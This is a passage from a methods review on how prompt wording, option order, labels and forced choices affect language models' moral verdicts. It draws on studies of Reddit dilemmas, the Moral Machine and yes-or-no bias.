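The content of the instructions may matter more than their phrasing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B which of two countries it preferred, either in a plain comparison or as part of a task such as writing a news article or a school essay. Changing the task shifted the preferences far more than paraphrasing the request did. The study tested only one model and did not ask a moral question, but its finding fits the Reddit results, where light edits to a post had much less effect than new instructions.

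### Flips in ambiguous cases

Flips were most common in posts without a clear culprit. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that, across the 11 rewrites, models changed a verdict of "no one at fault" 54.0% of the time and "all at fault" 50.6%, compared with 29.8% when they had blamed the narrator and 8.9% when they had blamed the other party. (Elsewhere the paper gives 30.2% for "no one at fault", but still calls it the most fragile verdict.) Of all the flips, 58% changed whether the narrator bore any blame.

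Repeated runs partly predict which posts' verdicts will flip. The researchers ran each model 15 times on 200 posts and used 14 of the runs to measure how divided its verdicts were. This measure correlated with the flip rate at 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.49 for DeepSeek, although the abstract gives a higher range of 0.37 to 0.71. A model can give the same answer on every rerun and still be sensitive to how the prompt is arranged. GPT-4.1 was the steadiest of the four models on reruns, yet moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 39% of its verdicts, the most of any model.

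Models also tend to disagree with each other on these same posts. In a follow-up with reasoning models, van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked for places where a model re-examined its conclusion in its written reasoning. When a model did this under every prompt, its verdicts agreed across prompts 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never did. Agreement between models fell from 81.7% on posts with little re-examination to 24.6% on posts with a lot. A researcher who selects dilemmas on which models disagree will therefore tend to get the ones where the prompt has the most influence.

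### Whether differences between models keep their direction

If Qwen blames narrators more often than Claude under one prompt, it may not do so under another, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva do not test whether it does. Flip rates cannot show this either, because two models could both change many verdicts and still differ by the same amount in how often they blame narrators, or change fewer and reverse that difference.

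Their figures do show that many individual disagreements depend on the prompt. On the same 100 posts, the system prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's, so GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on at least 28 posts where Claude did not. On each of those posts, the models went from agreeing to disagreeing, from disagreeing to agreeing, or from one pair of conflicting verdicts to another. The ranking of the two models by overall rate of blame could still have stayed the same.

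An appendix comes closest to addressing the question, but it covers the rewritten posts and not the instructions. Agreement between pairs of models rose by 0.6 percentage points on average after rewriting. It rose by 3.0 points for the first-person version and fell by 0.8 for the third-person one. GPT-4.1 shifted towards blaming the other party, while DeepSeek shifted towards blaming everyone. The level of agreement can therefore stay nearly constant even when there is considerable change in which models disagree and what they disagree about.

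Sometimes an instruction pushes every model in the same direction. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) let 12 models choose a compromise or a reframed solution instead of either side of a dilemma. All 12 chose these alternatives less often when the prompt no longer told them to consider ethics, feasibility and whether the choice would resolve the conflict. A shared shift distorts each model's estimate, but the comparison between models can still be accurate if the shifts are similar in size.

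### Apparent preferences in the Moral Machine

A badly balanced set of dilemmas can make a model's answering habit look like a moral preference. The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Kazuhiro Takemoto gave language models similar scenarios and reported their preferences about attributes such as age, sex and social status. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reproduced the results for Llama 2 7B and then examined how Takemoto's program had generated the scenarios.

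The program had spread the characters unevenly across the two options. In scenarios about age, the option that favoured the old was "Case 1" 6,385 times and "Case 2" 2,071 times. A model that always answered "Case 1", whatever the story, would appear to favour the old about three-quarters of the time. Llama 2 tended to answer "Case 1", and its supposed preferences for the old, the fit and men matched the imbalance.

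Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios so that each attribute was equally likely to appear in either option. For two versions of the open model OLMo, most of the preferences fell close to zero, and one of them chose "Case 2" 99% of the time, regardless of who was in the road. Larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4, still showed preferences, although many differed from those in the original study.

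Oh and Demberg next posed the balanced scenarios in 16 forms. Some changed the labels or their order, which the next section covers. Others changed only the punctuation between parts of the prompt, turned an instruction into a question or added a line to discourage refusals. None of the four models gave the same answer under all 16 forms more than 12.6% of the time. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason morally in dilemmas.

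That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Oh and Demberg sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and give no flip rate for an unchanged prompt. With the original labels, four unrelated edits each flipped between 10.9 and 11.7% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers. Rates that similar could mostly reflect random variation between runs. The model was also much steadier on some considerations than on others. For scenarios that differed on one attribute, they compared the answers to the original prompt and two altered ones, and counted a flip unless all three matched. Random guessing would produce a flip 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B's average flip rate was 16% for humans against pets, 22% for more lives against fewer and 70% for men against women. The model seems to have a fairly settled view on species and numbers but almost none on sex, and a single robustness score would not show this difference.

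A control experiment supports this reading. When one option killed people and the other spared them, Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with the original labels. It could follow the task, so its unstable answers came from the dilemmas themselves. Oh and Demberg interpret the instability as a failure to weigh values, but a model that was nearly indifferent between the options would behave the same way.

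### Why an earlier study found more consistency

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the models of their time. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent across paraphrases as, or more consistent than, the 81 people who answered the same kind of questions. For example, "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "In your view ..." are paraphrases of one question. GPT-4 wrote the questions, which number more than 8,000 on over 300 topics, counting every paraphrase and translation.

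Several differences between the studies help explain the contrast. Moore and colleagues asked models for opinions on topics, many of them uncontroversial, whereas the Moral Machine sets one group's lives against another's. The models in Moore and colleagues' study were less consistent on controversial topics, just as the Reddit flips were concentrated in ambiguous posts. Moore and colleagues' paraphrases also kept the answer format the same, while Oh and Demberg changed labels and layout. Model size also helps explain the contrast, since three of Oh and Demberg's four models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and the 70-billion-parameter model was the most consistent.

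Measures of consistency also differ. Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the answers, while a simpler measure counts only which answer is more likely. If a paraphrase moves the probability of "yes" from 0.52 to 0.48, the first measure barely changes, but the second shows a complete flip. The graded measure is better for estimating a model's stance, and the count is better for predicting whether a user will get different advice. Both can mislead. For example, a model that always splits 50/50 gets a perfect consistency score on the graded measure.

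Moore and colleagues judged the models against people, while Oh and Demberg expected no flips. People are a fairer standard for deciding whether a model has a stance, because wording and order sway human moral judgments too. Wasson and colleagues say it is still unsettled whether wording and order sway models more than people.

### When a verdict ought to change

A low flip rate is reassuring only if the model's answers do change when the meaning of a scenario changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 short scenarios, each reworded slightly in a way that greatly changed its meaning. In one, a person "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", and the reworded version ended with "to shave him".

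The researchers randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4, extremely unethical, to +4, extremely ethical. People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. GPT-4o mini also gave almost equal ratings to campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (3.86) and rightfully convicted ones (3.81), while people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35. Over all 30 scenarios, the average rating changed by 2.20 points for people, 0.42 for GPT-4o mini and 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o mini would have had the best score of the models tested in a test of robustness to paraphrase, because its ratings so often failed to reflect changes in meaning.

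Rewording the scenarios also affected agreement between models. Any two models' ratings correlated at 0.97 or more on the original scenarios, but the correlation between GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 fell to 0.71 on the reworded ones. Part of that gap probably reflects which model noticed the changed word rather than a difference in moral judgment. The models are old and some of the scenarios are deliberately absurd (in one, a person closes a lift door on "an elderly mosquito"), so the size of the effect may be different in current models. Developers and users would need to run a similar test on those models to find out.

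### When two forms ask the same question

Everything so far depends on deciding which changes should not affect a verdict. A change of narrator is harder to classify than fixing a typo, which clearly should not affect it, or replacing "shame" with "shave", which clearly may.

A first-person account is testimony from someone with a stake in the outcome. If a narrator writes that a flatmate had agreed to move out, a careful reader may wonder whether the flatmate would tell it the same way. A neutral third-person account presents the agreement as a fact. Both accounts describe the same events, but the reader has more reason to believe the third-person one and can reasonably reach a different verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva similarly acknowledge that their rewrites can alter how much agency or intention a person seems to have, which can be morally relevant.

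With the neutral version, verdicts that blamed only the narrator or only the other party became less common, and blame moved towards both parties or neither. If the models had simply discounted the narrator's own testimony and trusted the neutral version more, they should have sided with the narrator more often, since the posts tell the narrator's side. The flips were therefore not necessarily reasonable, though the new labels make it hard to say what explains the shift.

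The sentences designed to push blame raise the same problem. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator's conduct, and a judge should take it into account. "I don't think I did anything wrong here" adds no event to the story, but it may suggest a lack of remorse. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea despite her anxiety. When the second sentence replaced his closing question, three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes cues like these, which indicate which option to favour, from most paraphrases, which do not.

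When a reasonable judge could answer two versions of a dilemma differently, it is safer to treat them as separate dilemmas. Researchers can still compare models on each one, because every model receives the same text. They should not average a model's verdicts across the two versions and call the result a stance, or count a change of verdict between them as an error. One model may give more weight than another to how a story is told, and that could itself be a moral difference worth reporting.

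### Checking equivalence before comparing models

Researchers can first write down what must stay fixed: the events, what each person knew and intended, who is asking, and the moral term in the question. This catches changes to the question that look like mere rewording. For example, Oh and Demberg tried a wording that replaced "better for autonomous driving" with "better for you", which asks about a different interest. Moore and colleagues found a subtler case when they reviewed their English paraphrases. Asking whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants is not quite the same as asking whether doing so is the government's responsibility. They removed three of 657 paraphrases on controversial topics for reasons like this, and none of 396 on uncontroversial ones.

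Independent readers provide a second check, but only if the task is hard enough that a careless reader would fail it. Moore and colleagues asked annotators whether sets of paraphrased questions in other languages all meant the same thing, and report that the annotators rated them as equivalent more often than chance, which is a low bar. Reviewers in the Reddit audit passed almost everything, so the results could have come from either careful or inattentive reviewers. Adding some altered versions like those of Schröder and colleagues would help tell the two apart, because a reviewer who accepts "shave" as a paraphrase of "shame" is not reading closely enough. Giving the same altered versions to the models would show whether their answers also reflect changes in meaning.

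Researchers can also assign people at random to different versions and compare their verdicts. Similar verdicts support the claim that the versions are equivalent. If the verdicts differ, that is a good reason to recheck the texts, although people may also be reacting to irrelevant wording. Researchers can also ask each model factual questions about every version, such as who made a promise and whether anyone broke it. If a model gives different facts for two versions, its change of verdict may come from how it read the story.

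Changing one feature at a time makes any remaining effect easier to explain. For the Reddit posts, this would mean testing all four combinations of narration (first or third person) and labels (the forum's or the neutral ones). Researchers could then measure the effect of the narrator separately from the effect of the vocabulary.

Researchers need to make these decisions before they see the verdicts. If they discard a form because it reversed the models' verdicts, the remaining forms will agree by construction, and a difference between two models will look more stable than it is.

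## Option order, labels and yes-or-no questions

Suppose a researcher asks "Do you approve of helping her to die? Answer yes or no", and a model replies "no". The reply could reflect disapproval of the act, a tendency to answer "no", or a tendency to choose whichever option comes last. Repeating the same question cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researcher has to vary the question so that disapproval, the word "no" and the last position do not always coincide.

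### "No" to a question and its reverse

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that most of the models tested leaned towards "no" in moral dilemmas, so their advice could flip when the question was reversed. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model contradicts itself if it answers "no" both when asked whether the person leaves the call to help and when asked whether they stay on the call instead.

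*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. The first gave 285 people and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems of cooperation, such as saving water in a drought. The second, with 474 people, added logically equivalent rewordings, and the third, with 491, used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. In the Reddit cases, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models, according to 404 Media. The spread between models matters as much as the size of the bias, because two models with the same stance but different leanings towards "no" can answer the same question differently.

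Cheung and colleagues also found that the models had a stronger omission bias, or preference for inaction, than people did. In the cooperation problems, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it did not. Unlike a bias toward answering "no", a preference for inaction could be a moral view, since many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. If "yes" always means acting, a study cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from a bias toward "no".

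The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, while the version without fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on psychology experiments did not. This evidence comes from one family of models, but if chatbot training causes the biases, their strength may vary between companies that train their chatbots differently.

### Stance and bias

Asking a question and its reverse makes it possible to measure stance and bias separately. Let $p(+)$ be the probability that a model endorses an act when endorsing it means answering "yes", as in "Do you approve?". Let $p(-)$ be the probability that it endorses the same act when that means answering "no", as in "Do you oppose?". Then

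$$z = p(+) + p(-) - 1, \qquad b = p(+) - p(-)$$

The stance $z$ runs from −1 for a model that always rejects the act to +1 for one that always endorses it. The bias $b$ is positive for a model that leans towards "yes", negative for one that leans towards "no", and zero if reversing the question makes no difference.

Suppose that model A endorses an act with probability 0.9 when asked "Do you approve?" and 0.3 when asked "Do you oppose?", and that model B endorses it with probability 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. Both have a stance of 0.2, but A's bias is +0.6 and B's is −0.6. A researcher who asks only the first question will report that 90% of A's answers and 30% of B's endorse the act, while one who asks only the second will report those percentages swapped.

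Rearranging the formulas gives $p(+) = (1 + z + b)/2$. The gap between two models on a single question is therefore half the difference in their stances plus half the difference in their biases. The answers to that question alone don't show how much each contributed.

### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

Huang (2026) accepted Cheung and colleagues' finding and investigated its cause in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*. The revised version, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, covers ten models in 23 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Huang made 1,353,104 calls, each in a fresh conversation at temperature 1. Nineteen of the 20 dilemmas use Cheung and colleagues' text word for word. Some models refused the two veterinary dilemmas, so the main results cover the other 18.

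Huang first measured stance without relying on yes-or-no answers. Each model rated how acceptable an act was in response to 24 forms of the question, which varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), which end of it meant "acceptable", the wording, and whether the question concerned the act or its alternative. The average, $\theta$, runs from −1 to +1. Positive values mean the model favours the act with the better consequences, and negative values mean it favours the moral rule against that act. The typical spread of $\theta$ between forms was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, while the dilemmas covered at least 1.35 of the scale's two units. In the median configuration, random variation between repeats accounted for only about 10% of the variation between forms, so repeating one form more times would have improved the estimate little.

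For the yes-or-no questions, Huang combined two verbs with two answer orders, giving four versions. Changing "approve" to "oppose" switches which answer endorses the act, and changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" switches which answer comes last. The bias $b$ in the usual "yes or no" order is then exactly the sum of a bias towards a word, which stays the same when the order changes, and a bias towards a position, which reverses.

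The word "no" is still always the negative answer, so this crossing cannot separate the effect of the word from the effect of its role. Huang therefore replaced the words with labels, as in "'A' for yes or 'B' for no", and tested all eight combinations of verb ("approve" or "oppose"), label meaning and printed order. *Verdict attachment* is the remaining tendency to choose the answer that means "yes", or the one that means "no", regardless of the verb, label or order.

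| Model and reasoning setting | Bias $b$ in "yes or no" order | Word | Position | Verdict attachment with A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5, off | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5, none | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
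| GPT-5.4 mini, none | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

In the first three columns of results, negative numbers mean a pull towards "no" or towards the last option. In the final column, positive numbers mean a pull towards the answer that affirms the question.

Sonnet 4.5's bias of −0.91 means that it answered "no" about 95% of the time, averaged over "approve" and "oppose". Most of this bias came from a preference for the word "no". If "no" came first, the model's preference for the second option would work against its preference for the word, and the bias would shrink to about −0.5. With the letters A and B, the model had almost no preference for the negative answer, which suggests that it favoured the word "no" rather than rejection itself. However, the estimate for letters is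 based on only 11 dilemmas, because many of the model's replies were unreadable.

Biases this different can easily be mistaken for moral disagreement. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 mini's bias was +0.19. If GPT-5.4 mini had the same stances as Sonnet 4.5, the two models' approval rates on the ordinary question would still differ by 55 percentage points, which is half the difference between their biases.

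Models can also be biased towards a particular letter. With reasoning off, Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of 0.40 towards one of the two letters, and Opus 5 had a pull of 0.32. When Huang used the numerals 1 and 2 instead, Opus 5's pull fell to 0.01, but Sonnet 4.5's was still 0.23.

### A bias that the ordinary question misses

GPT-5.6 Luna looks almost unbiased when it answers "yes" or "no", but its verdict attachment with letters was +0.42, the largest in the study. Its average results imply that it chose the letter for "yes" 57% of the time when asked whether it approved of these acts and 85% of the time when asked whether it opposed them. With letters, asking only about approval would therefore suggest that Luna endorsed the acts 57% of the time, while asking only about opposition would suggest 15%.

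The first version of the paper concluded that verdict attachment was close to zero in every frontier model. The revision found it mainly in models that the first version did not test, including Luna, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini. The ordinary question does not show it, for reasons that are unclear. A pull towards the word "no" might cancel it in the ordinary question, or the extra step of turning an answer into a letter might create it.

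Luna's verdict attachment also depends on how the question is reversed. In a supplement, Huang replaced the single-word change from "approve" to "oppose" with two complete questions about opposite courses of action, closer to Cheung and colleagues' method. Luna's attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which chance could explain, and its ordinary yes-or-no answers showed a pull of −0.29 towards "no". Under the same change, Haiku's bias grew from −0.74 to −0.94. There is good evidence that these models have a large bias, but its size and type depend on both the model and how the question is asked.

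Answering "no" to both "approve" and "oppose" may not be a mistake, since someone with no view could honestly do so. Huang treats the verbs as opposites, but offers evidence against neutrality as the explanation. The models committed to a course of action in nearly all their free-text answers, and the pull towards "no" mostly vanished when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no". Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were both close to undecided on almost all the dilemmas, yet only Sonnet 4.5 showed a strong pull towards "no". Neutrality would not explain Luna's pattern either, because a neutral judge would not say that it both approved and opposed.

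### Why bias depends on the dilemmas

If a model is certain that an act is wrong, reversing the question will barely affect its answers, so a study that uses only easy dilemmas will find little bias. To estimate susceptibility separately from the choice of dilemmas, Huang fitted a curve to each model's answers:

$$p(\pm) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

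The susceptibility $m$ measures how far a change in the form shifts the model along its own stance scale. The decisiveness $s$ measures how sharply the model's answers switch from rejection to endorsement as $\theta$ passes zero, and is smaller for more decisive models. Decisiveness is distinct from temperature, since $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 even though Huang ran every configuration at temperature 1.

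For Haiku with reasoning off, the word pull has $m = -0.42$ and $s = 0.375$. When Haiku's graded stance on a dilemma is zero, the curve predicts that it endorses the act 25% of the time if endorsing it means answering "yes" and 75% if it means answering "no". At a stance of +0.7, the predictions are 68% and 95%, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 27 even though the susceptibility is the same.

A bias near zero can therefore have different causes. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was nearly undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed no detectable bias towards either word. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly undecided on only three, so its small average bias is weak evidence of how it would behave on harder cases. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive that its susceptibility could not be estimated precisely from the data.

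Huang tested the curve by using it to predict Haiku's answers to ten new dilemmas. It predicted a word pull of −0.44 and a position pull of −0.37, and the observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, correlating with the results at only 0.20 for the word pull and 0.39 for the position pull. The old average would have predicted the new position pull better than the curve did. The curve helps explain why the bias shrinks on easy cases, but this test gives little reason to trust it for correcting single answers.

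Decisiveness also complicates comparisons between models. If two unbiased models both have a graded stance of +0.2, but one has $s = 0.1$ and the other has $s = 0.5$, the first endorses the act 88% of the time and the second 60%. Comparing $\theta$ or $m$ between models assumes a shared scale, which Huang's study does not establish (see the section on splitting the variation).

### Reasoning effort

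Letting a model reason before it answers often reduced its bias. With a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, Sonnet 4.5's bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. At maximum effort, Opus 5's bias shrank from −0.32 to −0.04. Maximum effort also reduced Sonnet 4.6's position pull from −0.13 to −0.02, but left its word pull at about −0.15.

The GPT models followed different patterns. GPT-5.4 mini's yes-or-no bias worsened from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort. Luna's bias barely changed across the same settings (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but its verdict attachment improved from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22, so measuring only the yes-or-no bias would have missed the improvement.

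A model may not reason even when asked to. At low effort, Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99.1% of calls, Sonnet 4.6 on 96.5% and Luna on 60.5%. Even with a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven. Two models with the same setting may therefore differ because only one reasoned, so a comparison needs to report the number of reasoning tokens each model used as well as the setting.

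Sonnet 4.6's results at maximum effort need some caution because Huang collected them about two weeks after the model's other results, so they may also reflect changes in the service. The program that read the answers also failed on about 35% of the yes-or-no replies, nearly always because the model had put its answer in bold with a full stop. Including those replies reduces the word pull to −0.11, but the position pull still almost disappears.

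### What counterbalancing can and cannot fix

Counterbalancing means asking about each dilemma equally often in every order and with every labelling, so that preferences for a position or label cancel out in the average. Two verbs, two label assignments and two orders make eight versions of each question. Every model has to receive the same mix of versions, because if "yes" came last more often for one model than for another, their answers could differ for that reason alone.

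The versions must also separate features that normally occur together, such as an option's label and its position. Oh and Demberg found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' answers in the Moral Machine scenarios. If "Case 1" always comes first, swapping the stories between the two cases cancels out a preference for the first case but cannot show whether the model favours its label or its position. The result may therefore not carry over to a study with other labels.

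Using the same format for every respondent does not make a comparison fair if the respondents have different response habits. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that position and labels can bias ChatGPT and Claude, but keeps the original human questionnaire for its main analysis to allow a direct comparison. Huang notes that people answering written surveys tend to favour the first options, whereas the Claude models with large position effects favoured the last. A fixed order can therefore push people and models, or two different models, in opposite directions.

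Even complete counterbalancing cannot recover a stance that a model's answers don't reflect. A model that says "no" to everything looks undecided, as did Model Q, which always picked the first option, because $p(+) = 0$ and $p(-) = 1$ give a stance of zero on every dilemma. The sizes of $z$ and $b$ can add up to no more than 1, so Sonnet 4.5's average bias of −0.91 in the "yes or no" order limits its average stance to at most 0.09 in either direction. If another model had a stance of 0.6 on some of these dilemmas, the gap would not be evidence of moral disagreement, because Sonnet 4.5's answers carried almost no moral information. Researchers need to report $b$ alongside $z$ so that readers can rule out this explanation.

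### Answers in the model's own words

Free-text answers avoid the problem because there is no answer word or label for the model to favour. Huang told the models that they had to decide, asked what they would do, and told them to state a single course of action without using "yes", "no" or a letter. Two other language models, from different companies, then separately read each reply and recorded which course it chose, if any.

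Both readers found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies from 21 configurations. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. In all 159 disagreements, one reader found a commitment and the other did not. Reversing the order of the options given to the readers changed none of 2,257 pairs of committed classifications. Across dilemmas, the median correlation between the resulting choices and the counterbalanced yes-or-no stances was 0.87.

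Agreement here was much better than in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit study, where the model that sorted free advice often disagreed with human annotators. Huang's readers had an easier task, because each dilemma had only two courses of action and the prompt required a decision. The remaining difficulty is deciding whether a reply commits to anything. Huang also checked 120 deliberately difficult replies without seeing the readers' answers, and agreed with them about commitment in 88% and 78% of cases. Using free text also doesn't change the wording of the story, and asking what a model would do differs from asking whether an act is acceptable.

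Getting the same result from different methods can support a claim that models disagree. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash's graded stance was +0.99, while the frontier models averaged −0.67. When Huang reversed the scale, Gemini's high ratings became low ones, as they should, and its free-text answers chose the same side. A preference for high numbers, the word "yes" or the first option would not produce this pattern. Huang read only about 20 of the raw replies on the dilemmas where Gemini differed most, but in those Gemini argued from consequences, while other models gave more weight to moral rules.

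### Changes under one model name

Huang's supplement reports drift in Sonnet 4.6 between June and August 2026. Anthropic's documentation describes the model's identifier as a fixed snapshot, although the software that serves the model can change. Over those months, a measure of the model's order effect with reasoning off fell from −0.176 to −0.091. The model also stopped reasoning at the low-effort setting and began to refuse the veterinary dilemmas. Its yes-or-no bias stayed at −0.273, so tracking that bias alone would have missed these changes. The size of the fall in the order effect is uncertain because the comparison covered only 11 matched groups of questions.

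Other models answered repeated questions more consistently. When Huang resent identical prompts after two to four weeks, Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and Haiku 97.5%. Luna did so only 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days, which may reflect ordinary random variation.

The way a question is sent to the model can also affect the answer. Command-line coding tools add their own instructions to the researcher's question. In its default setup, Claude's tool added a system prompt of 17,766 characters and descriptions of 30 tools. Gemini 3 Flash's graded stances differed by an average of 0.335 between an earlier collection through such a tool and a later one through direct calls. This difference was larger than the typical spread between question forms, though the time between the two collections may have contributed.

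Drift within a configuration could explain part of any difference between two forms in Huang's main data. Huang asked the questions one form at a time instead of mixing the forms, and 13 of the 23 configurations took a week or more to collect.

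## Refusals, hedging and forced choices

Every control described so far requires a verdict, but models often do not give one. A *non-answer* is a reply that commits to neither side of a dilemma. Researchers often give all non-answers the same code, although they have different causes, some unrelated to morality.

### What a non-answer may indicate

A refusal declines the task ("I'm sorry, I can't answer that") and may come from safety training that makes a model cautious about discussing killing or suicide. A hedge discusses the considerations without choosing, perhaps because the model leans neither way or because its training discourages taking sides on contested questions. "It depends" means that the right verdict varies with facts the question leaves out, and a clarifying question requests those facts. An unreadable reply may contain a clear verdict that the researcher's program failed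 to find.

A single code can hide these differences. In Huang's data, the program flagged 121 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's replies as refusals, but in 118 of them the model had discussed the dilemma and declined only to put a moral question on a numeric scale. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, read 100 replies that chose no option on a political questionnaire. In 95, the model said it could not express an opinion. Yet only 6 of the 100 were outright refusals, while 63 argued for both sides and 22 argued for one. Treating all 100 as missing data would discard the lean visible in those 22.

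Models also differ in how often they ask for more information. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six models 100 short requests such as "Comfort a friend whose father just passed away". Claude Opus 4.7 asked a clarifying question in 60 cases, Llama 3.3 70B in 42, and the other four models in 5 or fewer. These rates may not carry over to moral dilemmas, because the requests call for writing rather than a verdict and the clarifying-question label also covers off-task replies. When the prompt added a content instruction, such as to be "excessively cheerful", the clarifying questions disappeared in all six models. Opus instead declined the instruction and offered an alternative in 91 cases. Its questions therefore seem to have depended on how much the request left open.

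Researchers disagree about whether a refusal is itself a moral judgment. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) argues that refusals embed values that developers programmed into a system or that the system learned. Studies of models' internal activity give some reason to distinguish refusals from moral judgments. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the activity associated with deciding to refuse was distinct from that associated with making a moral judgment, clearly in OLMo and Llama models and less clearly in Qwen. The paper notes that this does not prove that refusals ignore moral content. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models abstain through partly shared mechanisms whether the reason is ambiguity, missing knowledge or safety. Even if a refusal expresses a value, or a developer's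 policy of silence (see the section on stable differences), it does not show which side of the dilemma the model favours.

### The case against forced choice

A researcher can avoid most gaps with a *forced choice*, which allows only the listed verdicts. Röttger and colleagues made the best-known case against forced choices. They studied the Political Compass Test, which asks people to agree or disagree with 62 propositions and has no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models had used prompts meant to force a choice.

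When Röttger and colleagues left out the instruction forcing models to choose an option, none of the ten models they tested chose one for every proposition. Three of the four GPT models never chose one, and the most compliant model, from Mistral, chose one for 75.8% of the propositions. Röttger and colleagues argue that a model's choice is poor evidence about its values if the model takes sides only when forced.

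The instruction also affected models differently. Both versions of GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers however strongly the prompt was worded, whereas the GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time. Llama 2 models picked an option when told to, but stopped doing so when the prompt added "or I will lose my job". Giving every model the same forcing prompt therefore does not guarantee that they all answer, or that those that do are responding to the same pressure.

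Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to write freely, for example in a blog post. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in its own writing. No proposition changed in the other direction, which suggests that a tendency to agree contributed to the multiple-choice results. The writing prompts also demanded a clear stance, so the experiment doesn't compare forced answers with unforced ones.

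Newer models answer more readily. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, politically loaded multiple-choice questions, and each model gave a usable answer at least 97% of the time. But a high response rate does not show that a model would take a side if it did not have to.

### What happens when models may abstain

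In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models with and without neutral options. They first asked the models which of two values, such as privacy or truthfulness, should generally take priority. They then presented 3,000 concrete dilemmas in which each action favoured certain values. The forced version offered two choices, and the expanded version added "equal" and "depends".

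When given the extra options, models answered neutrally on 48.2% to 100% of questions about abstract values. In the concrete dilemmas, Llama models mostly still chose a side, but versions of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model almost never did. A forced-choice test would therefore compare choices that the Llama models usually make anyway with choices that the Mistral versions rarely make unless forced.

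Mahajan and colleagues also ranked each model's values separately from the abstract questions and from the dilemmas, then compared the two rankings. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when both sets of questions forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers and the researchers excluded those answers, probably because this removed noise from comparisons in which the model had only a weak preference. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models, because too few choices remained to support a ranking.

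The neutrality rates may overstate how undecided the models were. The neutral options were always C and D, so a preference for later options would have looked like neutrality. A model could also sensibly answer "depends" when asked whether privacy outranks truthfulness in general, yet have a clear view about a particular case.

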